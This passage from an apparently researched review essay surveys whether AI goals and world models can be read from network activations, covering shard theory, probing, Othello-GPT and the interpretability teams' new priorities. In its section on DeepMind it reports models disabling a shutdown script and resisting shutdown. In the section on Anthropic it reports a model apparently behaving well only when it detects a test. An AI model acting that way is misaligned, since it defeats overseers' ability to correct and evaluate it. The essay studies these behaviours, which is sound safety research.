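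Shah also asked why training would leave a place where a developer could insert a new goal. If a developer could replace whatever part chooses the system's tasks with a hard-coded goal, without crippling the system, training could have done the same already. Wentworth answered that only the outermost call to the search needs to change. This identifies where the new goal would go, but doesn't explain why training would have left that place easy to edit.

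These objections are stronger against changing a goal than against reading one. Someone could inspect Stockfish's scoring function, even if replacing it would ruin the engine's play. Developers who could detect a bad goal could retrain the network instead of editing it. If every shortcut serves the same goal, the goal leaves traces in many places, which may make it easier to detect.

A small internal edit would be evidence against the argument if it made a network pursue a new target almost as well as a network trained on that target, and if the new target differed enough to make the old shortcuts useless. Some of the maze experiments described later edit the network's representation of where the cheese is. This changes the destination, but the task is still to reach a location. Turning a cheese-seeker into an agent that visits every dead end would be a harder test.

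### Whether "search" is definite enough to look for

Under a common definition, proposed by Hubinger and colleagues in 2019, a system is an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. NicholasKees and janus found this hard to turn into a test. Looser definitions also cover systems that few people would say are pursuing a goal, such as an image classifier, which narrows a huge range of possible pictures down to one label.

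Familiar search algorithms generate candidates, score them and refine the best, but people often search in other ways. A chess player may look for threats first, because any good plan must deal with them, and then consider moves. A network that did the same might hold no complete plans in its activations, and its intermediate steps might never refer to the final target. An experiment that uses linear probes to look for candidate moves would miss this kind of search.

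Transformers also make some kinds of search difficult. Each token passes through the layers once, so the number of sequential steps per token is fixed. Different layers have different weights, so a network that needs to score positions at five stages in a row may have to learn the scoring procedure five times. A model that writes out its reasoning can get around this, because each new token goes through the same layers again. Its search may then be partly in the text and partly in the activations.

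The AI safety researcher Rubi Hudson tried to define search in a way that covers all its variants. Search can range over actions, outcomes or points in between, and it can add options, discard them, merge them or rank them without scoring them. Hudson defined it roughly as a process that starts with some sets of options, repeatedly produces new sets from them, and ends by choosing an action. Hudson called this definition too broad to be useful for finding search in a network. Many processes that satisfy it have no consistent objective, so finding such a process might reveal nothing about a goal.

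Hudson suggested looking for the steps of a search instead, such as evaluating or eliminating options. This fits the definition of a goal representation, which doesn't require any particular algorithm, so researchers can look for a goal without first agreeing on what counts as search.

A component that scores options would be good evidence if raising an option's score made the network choose it. It would be better evidence if it also took a description of the target as an input, so that changing the description reordered the scores. NicholasKees and janus recommend looking for this separation between search and target, since a search that handles many targets cannot have one target built into it. Such a component would be something definite to find, even if the word "search" remained vague.

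### Many drives instead of one goal

According to shard theory, a network has goals, but no single goal controls all its behaviour. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises the original proposal by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, which describes human values as "shards", influences on decisions that are shaped by past rewards and activated by particular situations. If a friend's smile feels rewarding, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend. Advocates expect something similar in AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward.

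A standard example is a baby who has learned to want juice. In a toy model, the juice shard has a strength of 2 when a bottle is in view and 0 otherwise, while a shard for playing always has a strength of 1. If the chance of following each shard is proportional to e raised to its strength, the baby goes for the juice 73% of the time when the bottle is in view and 27% of the time when it isn't. A researcher who recorded only scenes with a bottle would conclude that the baby's main goal was juice.

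But a single goal could produce the same behaviour, because juice takes less effort to get when the bottle is nearby. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher would have to keep the effort constant while changing the cues. Shard theory also lacks a precise definition of a shard and a procedure for finding one in a network. This makes the theory hard to test, since almost any behaviour fits some collection of drives.

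Training may also reduce the number of drives. Shard theorists themselves expect that shards which plan ahead will gain influence by steering the agent away from situations that activate other shards. In the toy model, if the playing shard's strength rises to 5 while the juice shard stays at 2, the baby goes for visible juice only 5% of the time. Training on more varied tasks could also leave fewer drives, because fewer stand-ins for reward work on all of them.

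Shard theory predicts that a network has separate components that control behaviour in different situations, so disabling one would leave the others working. A single component that redirects behaviour in every situation, including those not used to find it, would count against the theory. If the theory is right, researchers could still find the separate components, but a probe trained in one situation could miss the component that matters in another.

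### A goal as an observer's description

The most radical objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what a chess computer will do. We can work from the physics of its parts, from the design of its program, or from what he called the intentional stance. Taking the intentional stance means treating the computer as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. In his view, something is an intentional system only in relation to someone who is using this strategy to explain and predict its behavior.

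*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) opens with Dennett's example of a programmer who says of a rival's chess program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark is useful because an opponent can count on chasing the queen around the board, but nothing in the program represents a rule about getting the queen out early. *On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler, 2000) summarises the general position that beliefs and desires need not be internal states that help to cause behaviour.

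Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, apply the idea to language models. They count a system as having a belief to the extent that attributing the belief predicts what the system does. On this view, an explicit representation may be enough for a belief but isn't necessary. Their example is a chess program that often makes discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program might find each attack by looking ahead, without any internal feature for discovered attacks. The three researchers don't think language models work in quite this way, but the example shows that a pattern of behaviour could have no common internal cause for a probe to detect.

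However, a program that looks ahead in this way still needs a method for scoring positions, and that method represents its goal. Both chess examples show that an observer can name a habit that is not represented inside the system, but they do not show that the system's goal is also unrepresented.

Smith and colleagues also explain why goals are harder to attribute to language models than to animals. An observer who knows two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions can often infer the third. A dog probably wants food, so its behaviour near a closed cupboard is a clue to what it believes is inside. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are uncertain. Reducing training loss is a poor candidate for what the model desires, just as few animals think about maximising their number of descendants.

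Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They start with a behavioural measure by MacDermott and colleagues, which scores an agent by how well one can predict its choices by assuming it pursues a given goal. In a maze without cheese, a mouse that wants cheese may behave just like one that doesn't. Rajcic and Søgaard largely accept that testing the mouse in other mazes deals with that case. Their objection about how precisely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry, and each of these descriptions can be made more specific.

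They also object to looking inside the system. Different systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, and part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse may find cheese by searching for something yellow, with no representation of cheese. But in this case the internal reading would be more useful than the observer's description, because we could correctly predict from it that the mouse will run to a lemon.

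To support their case, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained probes to identify which task a network had learned from its raw weights. Neither linear nor non-linear probes did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard concluded that networks don't encode goals directly.

The result may instead reflect how many sets of weights compute the same thing. For example, a network that multiplies its input first by a and then by b computes abx:

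| Weights (a, b) | Function |
|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 6x |
| (−2, −3) | 6x |
| (2, −3) | −6x |
| (−2, 3) | −6x |

No linear probe on a and b can separate the two functions, but multiplying the weights does. A non-linear probe could learn to multiply them here, but larger networks have many more equivalent versions, and 1,000 examples may be too few. The experiment also provides little evidence about activations within one network, where the coordinates stay the same. If someone aligned the coordinates of different networks and a probe then identified the goals of networks it wasn't trained on, that would be direct evidence against Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion.

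Rajcic and Søgaard draw their best evidence for an alternative from a study by El-Gaby and colleagues, in which neurons in mice tracked progress through a task. They take this to mean that an animal can reach a goal without representing it explicitly. A similar neural network might contain a readable signal for being halfway through a task but nothing that specifies the goal.

One way to tell these possibilities apart is to combine two candidate goals. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) argues that goals are compositional, and that acting on a combined goal differs from blending the behaviour suited to each. For example, an agent might start in a corridor with cheese at the left end, two steps away, and a gem at the right end, five steps away. An agent with the goal of collecting both walks two steps left and then seven right, nine in total. An agent that tosses a coin at each step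 to decide whether to move towards the cheese or the gem, turning round at the ends, needs 59 steps on average to collect both. If activating two supposed goal representations together produced the nine-step route, they would be hard to explain as two habits.

### What behaviour leaves open

If a goal is a description that predicts behaviour, watching an agent for long enough does not guarantee that an observer will find it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves limits on what the observer can predict, even for an ideal agent that always chooses what it expects to be best and knows exactly what each choice leads to in training. These limits apply even though the observer sees all the agent's training behaviour and knows what the agent wants.

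Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. In training, it sees that treatment 0 works for 40% of patients and treatment 1 for 60%. Doctors then consider using it for patients who take a second drug, which fixes a blood-pressure variable Z at 1. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree on everything in training but disagree about these patients:

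| Situation | Treatment 0 works | Treatment 1 works | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, both models | 40% | 60% | 1 |
| Second drug, first model | 20% | 80% | 1 |
| Second drug, second model | 80% | 40% | 0 |

The observer cannot predict the AI's next choice because they cannot tell which model it has learned. Z was already 1 for only 40% of training patients, and the training data don't show how the other 60% would respond with Z at 1. Among the 40%, treatment 1 worked for everyone and treatment 0 for half. With the drug, treatment 1 could therefore work for anywhere between 40% and 100% of all patients, and treatment 0 for between 20% and 80%. Treatment 1's advantage lies between −40 and +80 percentage points, so the observer can't rule out either choice. If Z had been 1 for 90% of training patients, a 12-point advantage for treatment 1 among them would have been enough to show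 that it was better with the drug.

Watching the agent in several environments can narrow the range. But Bellot and colleagues prove that no amount of training behaviour can rule out any choice if the agent learns only that part of its environment has changed, not how. The same is true if the observer doesn't know what the agent wants and can't assume anything about how that relates to the measured outcome. The observer also can't tell from behaviour whether the agent regards its own decisions as fair, where fairness means that a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group.

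These theorems don't assume that the agent contains an explicit world model, only that such a model can describe its behaviour, so they are compatible with Dennett's view. They show that two descriptions can both fit all past behaviour and still disagree about the next action. Bellot and colleagues also show that some knowledge of the causal structure narrows the range of possible choices, which is a reason to look inside the network. If a reading of the medical AI's activations showed which of the two models it used, an overseer could predict its choice before any patient took the second drug. If such predictions were repeatedly correct, and edits reversed the choice, that would be strong evidence that the reading had found something in the network and not just a convenient description of it.

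## Must the mechanism be understood first, or are useful readings enough?

Suppose a reading of the medical AI's activations correctly predicts its choice of treatment for a hundred patients. Some researchers would rely on the reading for the next patient, while others would first want to know how the network computes and uses the signal, since some other signal could have given the same hundred predictions. The disagreement also affects what researchers work on. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from trying to explain whole networks and towards using readings that they only partly understand.

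### Why a label might need a mechanism

Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as a cycle in which researchers split a network into parts, describe what each part does and test the descriptions, then start again if the tests fail. A description is only a hypothesis until it has been tested, however natural it sounds.

"Goal" is a hard label to test because it depends on what later layers do with the information. Suppose steering sends the maze agent to the gem. The later layers may be comparing possible moves with the gem's position and picking the one that gets closest. Or the steering may trigger a habit of turning right, which has led to the gem in every maze so far. Someone who traced the connections could tell which is happening, because only the first explanation involves a comparison with the gem's position.

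A maze with the gem on the left would also expose the habit, but somebody has to think of building it. With a large language model, nobody can list all the situations in which two explanations would lead to different behaviour. Understanding the mechanism could reveal an explanation that nobody had thought to test. The strictest version of this argument is that only understanding the mechanism can justify the label. Sharkey and colleagues don't go that far, since they also accept causal interventions as confirmation.

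Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, give a small example of what tracing adds. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-choice questions, but accuracy fell to 48.1% when they added a statement suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer. They traced the drop to attention, the operation that moves information between tokens. Features for harm and refusal interacted to reduce the attention that certain components gave to the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. Without tracing, an observer might have suspected a plan to mislead the user, or a change in what the model represents as true.

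A contrast direction for refusal might have restored the accuracy just as well, without any tracing. But the tracing shows how refusal changes the answer, and no part of that process requires a multi-step plan to deceive. Tracing can also help researchers choose what to steer. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) reported in *Circuits Updates* that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether steering it will change behaviour.

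### Whether anyone can trace a large network

For years, the main obstacle to tracing circuits was that single neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and studied those features instead of the neurons.

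In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that this detour was mostly unnecessary. Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, helped find some of the original evidence for superposition and now thinks he misread it. He retrained the image model with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but at least 99% were in the new version. He also thinks that many neurons that seem to detect unrelated things started by detecting one thing and then extended to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself".

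Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, when a neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model. He warns that the new figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the researcher includes.

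*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises sharp criticism of the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's are compatible if they measure different things, since someone can know what most parts of a machine respond to without knowing how the machine works.

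Goodfire's follow-up study gives the claim about neurons firmer support. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write a description of each neuron they studied in a newer Qwen model, then tested the descriptions:

- A second model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
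- Replacing the neuron's strong activations with values simulated from the description undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the most that such a replacement could undo.
- Text written to fit the description made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy because it uses random text. The description "Colorado" would pass it even if the neuron responded only to Colorado's rivers. The other two tests are harder because the description must predict how strongly the neuron responds.

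testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, asks how the descriptions would do on unfamiliar inputs, such as gibberish, patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, and prompts designed to defeat its safety training. The reply proposes a simple standard, that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. This matters for goals, because a dangerous goal may affect behaviour only in situations that are rare in ordinary text.

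Even perfect descriptions of every neuron would not identify a network's goal. If the maze agent had one neuron for cheese, one for gems and one for walls, all correctly labelled, the labels would still not show which object it pursues, because that depends on how the neurons are connected.

Legible neurons could still help in the search for an unknown goal, because there are no labelled examples of such a goal and these neurons don't need any. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output. As detectors of harmful text, these neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so a trained probe is the better detector when labels exist. But the neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find behaviours hidden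 in fine-tuned models.

### Representation engineering

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) turned top-down search into a research programme in *Representation Engineering*. They borrowed the idea from cognitive neuroscience, where some researchers explain thought by tracing connections between neurons and others study patterns of activity across populations of neurons. Zou and colleagues applied the second approach to language models. To find a direction for honesty, for example, they instructed a model to be honest or dishonest as it produced statements, recorded the activations, and applied PCA to the differences. They used such directions to detect dishonesty and to steer the model.

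"Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency" recommends four kinds of test for a direction in a network's activations that is thought to represent a concept. The direction should track the concept on new inputs. Strengthening it should strengthen the related behaviour, suppressing it should weaken the behaviour, and restoring it should bring the behaviour back. The network causally uses a direction that passes all four tests, but the direction could still represent something narrower than its label. For example, a direction labelled "honesty" might represent only the style of honest-sounding text.

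### What DeepMind gave up

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up complete reverse engineering as its guiding aim. They were disappointed with the progress of such work, including their own. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, summarised Nanda's view: the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

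The team had already cut back its research on sparse autoencoders, which had taken up much of 2024. It had measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reproduced a network's activations using few features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how good a score had to be before the features could be trusted. Practical tests were more informative. The team had expected classifiers built on these features to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly didn't. Nanda and colleagues still recommend autoencoders for finding things nobody has thought to look for.

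The team now starts from a safety problem and chooses a proxy task, a test on today's models whose result should indicate progress on that problem. It tries the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning. Researchers can still explore out of curiosity, but the team aims to decide within about two weeks whether a line of work is producing anything testable. Nanda and colleagues regard full reverse engineering as one of several approaches that might work, and they don't want everyone to abandon it.

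Their investigation of shutdown resistance used no internal readings. When Gemini 2.5 Pro learned that it would be shut down before it finished a set of maths problems, it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused between two instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, although the behaviour looks like self-preservation. When the researchers made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. That is good evidence against a strong drive to survive in this setting, but other systems may behave differently. Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

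### What Anthropic changed

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic a year later. The team had focused mainly on a long-term attempt to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those interact. It now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring activations for misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise. One of its newer tools, the Jacobian lens, reads out concepts from a model's middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) refined this tool in *Circuits Updates*.

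DeepMind's researchers stressed that reverse engineering was progressing slowly, while Lindsey emphasized a growing need for internal readings. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Investigations of real incidents also often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

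These are good reasons to want internal readings, but they also make the readings harder to check. In the Gemini case, the researchers found a possible explanation in the written reasoning and could then test it. If a model writes down less of its reasoning, an overseer has less independent evidence that a reading is labelled correctly.

### When a method works for the wrong reason

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a reply to DeepMind's blog post, argues that a method can improve a safety metric without teaching anyone how the model works. If researchers judge methods by that metric, they will keep whatever improves it. Methods that look inside a model also take more resources than prompting or fine-tuning, so researchers will drop those that bring understanding but don't outperform them. The post's main example is the natural language autoencoder, which is trained to describe activations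 in words (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Its descriptions can help an audit even if some refer to reasoning that the activations don't contain.

The same doubt applies to the case Nanda and colleagues use to introduce their approach. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it detected that they were tests. Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for "this is an evaluation", computed from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. If the label is right, the subtraction revealed how the model behaves when it doesn't detect a test. But Nanda and colleagues point out that the direction might also contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused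 the bad behaviour.

The two explanations make the same prediction about the tests. They differ about real use, as these simplified figures show:

| What the subtraction does | Test, before | Test, after | Real use, before | Real use, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the suspicion of a test | 0% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Causes misbehaviour | 0% | 8% | 0% | 8% |

A researcher could replay records of real use with and without the subtraction and compare the results, provided the model treated the replays as real use. Nanda and colleagues don't believe the subtraction caused the misbehaviour, but they think researchers have to check whether it did.

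Their best reply to the critique is that a proxy task can itself test what a reading means. The task can be as simple as predicting the effect of an intervention, and the prediction can be one that follows only if the proposed meaning is right. They also warn against trusting a proxy for too long. A lie detector that responds only when a model thinks "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss every strategic lie.

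This reply also counts against the mechanism-first view. The circuit that Goel and colleagues found contains a "refusal" feature, and that label is itself a reading. They had to support it like any other reading, by intervening and checking the result. Tracing more of the network adds predictions that still have to be checked.

The reply is weaker on incentives, because a team under pressure can stop as soon as its score improves. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey's group reduces this risk by exploring a behaviour until they understand it, then using a task mainly as a final check.

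### What each side would accept as proof

A mechanism-first researcher would want to know where the network stores or generates the target, and how that information reaches whatever chooses between actions. Their account would have to predict the effects of changing the connections as well as the activations. It would also have to rule out other routes to the same behaviour, which is difficult because networks often compensate when a researcher disables one part. Some critics doubt that even a close causal match between an account and a network proves much, because such matches may be too easy to construct.

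Nanda and colleagues would accept less. They value experiments in which one team plants a goal in a model and another team tries to discover it. Success shows that a method can find a planted goal, but not that its reading of an ordinary model is correct. Their standard implies that such a reading should predict the effects of interventions, as well as the model's choices when rival goals would lead to different actions. It should also predict these better than simpler methods do, such as reading the prompt or the model's written reasoning.

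A reading that keeps predicting correctly in situations unlike those used to find it should impress both sides. They would still disagree about situations that nobody can test in advance, such as the first time a system could permanently disable its own oversight. A record of correct predictions gives some reason for confidence in those cases, but a complete account of the mechanism could show whether anything in the network would respond to that opportunity. Nobody has such an account of a large language model's goals, so for now the evidence has to come from interventions and predictions.

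## Do networks contain world models that a search can recover?

World models are a good test for searches of activations because researchers can often check the answer. For example, they can work out where every piece stands in a board game from the record of the game, whereas nobody knows for certain what a language model's goal is.

### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on transcripts of Othello games. In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The network, Othello-GPT, received only lists of squares in the order the players had filled them, with no board, rules or colours.

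After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, Othello-GPT made an illegal move its top prediction only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games can't explain this, because another version, trained without any game that opened on square C5 (about a quarter of all possible games), had an error rate of 0.02% on games it had never seen.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify every square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares, not much better than the 27% they misclassified on an untrained network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% at the network's best layer. Such a probe could in principle work out the board itself from traces of the moves, in which case its accuracy would not be evidence about the network. But the same kind of probe misclassified about 25% or more of squares on the untrained network,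 so training had made the board much easier to recover.

To test whether the network used this board, the researchers adjusted its activations until the probe decoded a board with one disc changed, then had the network predict the next move. They took as many of its top predictions as there were legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing. Over 1,000 edits, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, they averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. The unreachable boards are stronger evidence because the network could not have learned their legal moves in training.

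### Mine and yours instead of black and white

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that Othello-GPT does represent the board linearly, and that the earlier linear probes did poorly because they were trained on the wrong property, disc colour. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and a move's legality depends on which discs belong to the player about to move. When the discs were relabelled as "mine" and "yours" from that player's point of view, linear probes on the same network classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% when the labels were black and white.

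Suppose one activation is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". When Black is about to move, +1 means a black disc, and when White is about to move, it means a white one. To recover the colour, a probe must multiply this activation by another that tracks whose turn it is. A linear probe can't do this because it can only add, but a probe with a hidden layer can learn to. The 75% accuracy fits this explanation. About 53% of the squares were empty, so a probe that could tell empty squares from occupied ones but guessed the colour of each disc would be right roughly 76% of the time (53 + 47/2).

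The new labels also made editing simpler. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations changed a disc's owner with an average of 0.10 errors, and adding the "empty" direction erased a disc with an average of 0.02.

A failed probe can therefore mean that the researcher tested for the wrong variable. In Othello, the rules give clues to the right one, but someone searching for a goal has fewer clues. For example, if a language model represented wants relative to whoever is speaking, a linear probe for "what Alice wants" could fail on dialogues in the same way that the probe for "black" failed in Othello.

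Nanda and colleagues suggest that Othello-GPT uses other mechanisms alongside its board representation to find legal moves. From about move 30, it often had the right moves at an earlier layer than the one where probes could recover the whole board. Simpler rules may be enough by then, because any given empty square is more likely to be a legal move as the board fills up. Editing the board representation still changed the moves correctly in these late positions, with 0.11 errors on average, which suggests that the network was still using it.

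The basic finding holds across several networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on Othello and recovered the board layout without supervision, with up to 99% accuracy.

### Good predictions from an incoherent map

A network can predict legal moves almost perfectly and still have a poor world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Connect Four board with 1,000 rows and seven columns. Players drop discs until every column is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns are rarely full.

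Vafa and colleagues therefore proposed two tests that use longer continuations. The compression test takes two routes to the same place and checks that the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two routes to different places and checks that the model correctly identifies which continuations are valid after one but not the other.

They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and one from random walks. A perfect map would score 1 on both tests:

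| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered distances | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

They also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. Even the random-walk model's map had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

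When the researchers forced detours by replacing 10% of the shortest-route model's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 6%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 51% of the time when they replaced 75% of its turns this way.

Othello-GPT did well on both tests when trained on random games. A version trained on championship games did badly on both, even though older tests had shown little difference between the two versions. Random play and random walks cover many more situations than skilled play or efficient driving, which may be why networks trained on them learn more about their world.

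### What the taxi model represented

*Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models* objects that behavioural tests may not draw out everything a model represents. According to the paper, anyone who claims that a model lacks a robust world model should either look inside it or argue that their tests fully elicit what it can do.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk taxi model. They computed a contrast direction for each intersection by subtracting the overall average activation from the average at that intersection. At the best layer, these directions identified 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy.

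To test whether the model used them, Beckmann and colleagues subtracted the direction for the taxi's current intersection and added the one for another intersection next to the destination. The model then chose the turn that leads from the new intersection to the destination in 93% of 200 test scenes. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it 8% of the time when they used the directions of random intersections.

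They traced the model's errors to how it tracks its position. Its 4,516 intersection directions overlap because they are crowded into a small part of the residual stream. The signal for the current position weakens when a taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination, and a wrong intersection can then become the most active. These situations made up 0.1% of training but 5.4% of the test used to reconstruct the map. In 94 pairs of routes that failed the compression test, the activations still identified the correct shared intersection for both routes.

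Strengthening the correct position throughout the ride raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3% and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. This supports the diagnosis, although 0.69 is well short of a perfect score.

The reply's results support the low scores that the behavioural tests gave the two models trained on shortest routes. Only 13% of intersections met the 90% standard in one model and 17% in the other. The probes in the original study scored 91% and 92% on these models, but those figures are averages over examples. Busy intersections can count for more in such an average, so it can be high even when most intersections fall short of the standard. The original figures also come from trained probes at a different layer.

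The random-walk model also stored the direction of its destination separately from its map. Steering this signal made the taxi head in the chosen direction. Removing it left the turns legal but made the taxi far worse at reaching distant destinations, so an accurate map was not enough for those trips.

### Orbits without Newton's law

A network can also contain a world model but fail to apply it to new tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025) tested this by fine-tuning models on small datasets in which the right answer depends only on the state of the world. A model that relies on the state should give the same answer to new inputs that share a state, and usually different answers to inputs that don't.

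Their main experiment used a transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on 10 million sequences of planets orbiting simulated suns. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is perfect). The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They used software that searches for an equation to fit the model's predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the right law every time.

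A planet's mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the transformer may have had little chance to learn the mass from positions. But this does not explain why distance is missing from three of the five formulas.

The same method gave a poor result for Othello. A transformer trained on the game scored 0.70 for giving the same answer to different games that had reached the same board, while an untrained one scored 0.71. Vafa and colleagues found that models tended to group boards by their legal next moves. When fine-tuned to output the board itself, a model often produced a wrong board with exactly the right legal moves. The taxi model likewise had similar directions for intersections that allow the same turns, but it could still tell them apart.

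These findings are compatible with the successful edits to Othello-GPT. Probes and edits test a network as it is, whereas fine-tuning changes its weights and tests what it learns next. A network may use its model of the board to find legal moves and still learn a new task in some easier way. An overseer who reads a network's world model therefore can't assume that the network will use it in every task.

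### Why a capable agent must have learned how its world works

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment responds to its actions. Their proof gives a procedure for extracting this knowledge from the agent's choices, without looking at its activations.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, fixed rules and no dead ends. It also assumes that the agent can see the whole state and that, for every goal up to a certain length, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. With δ = 0 the agent matches the best possible one, and with δ = 0.5 it succeeds at least half as often.

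Suppose that a step to the right from an icy tile succeeds with probability p = 0.7, and a researcher who doesn't know p wants to find it. The researcher tells the agent to return to the tile and try the step ten times, and lets it choose between two goals, succeeding at most k times or succeeding more than k times. The agent must signal its choice with its first move, say up for "at most k" and down for "more than k". Since it has to attempt the same step each time, it can't influence the count, and can do well only by choosing the more likely goal.

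| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Ideal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than k |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than k |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most k |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most k |

The researcher raises k until the agent switches. An ideal agent switches at 7, so the estimate of p is 7/10. With δ = 0.5, the agent may choose a goal that is only half as likely as the other, so it might switch at 6, 7 or 8. In general, after N attempts the estimate p̂ satisfies

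|p̂ − p| ≤ √( p(1 − p) / (N(1 − δ)) )

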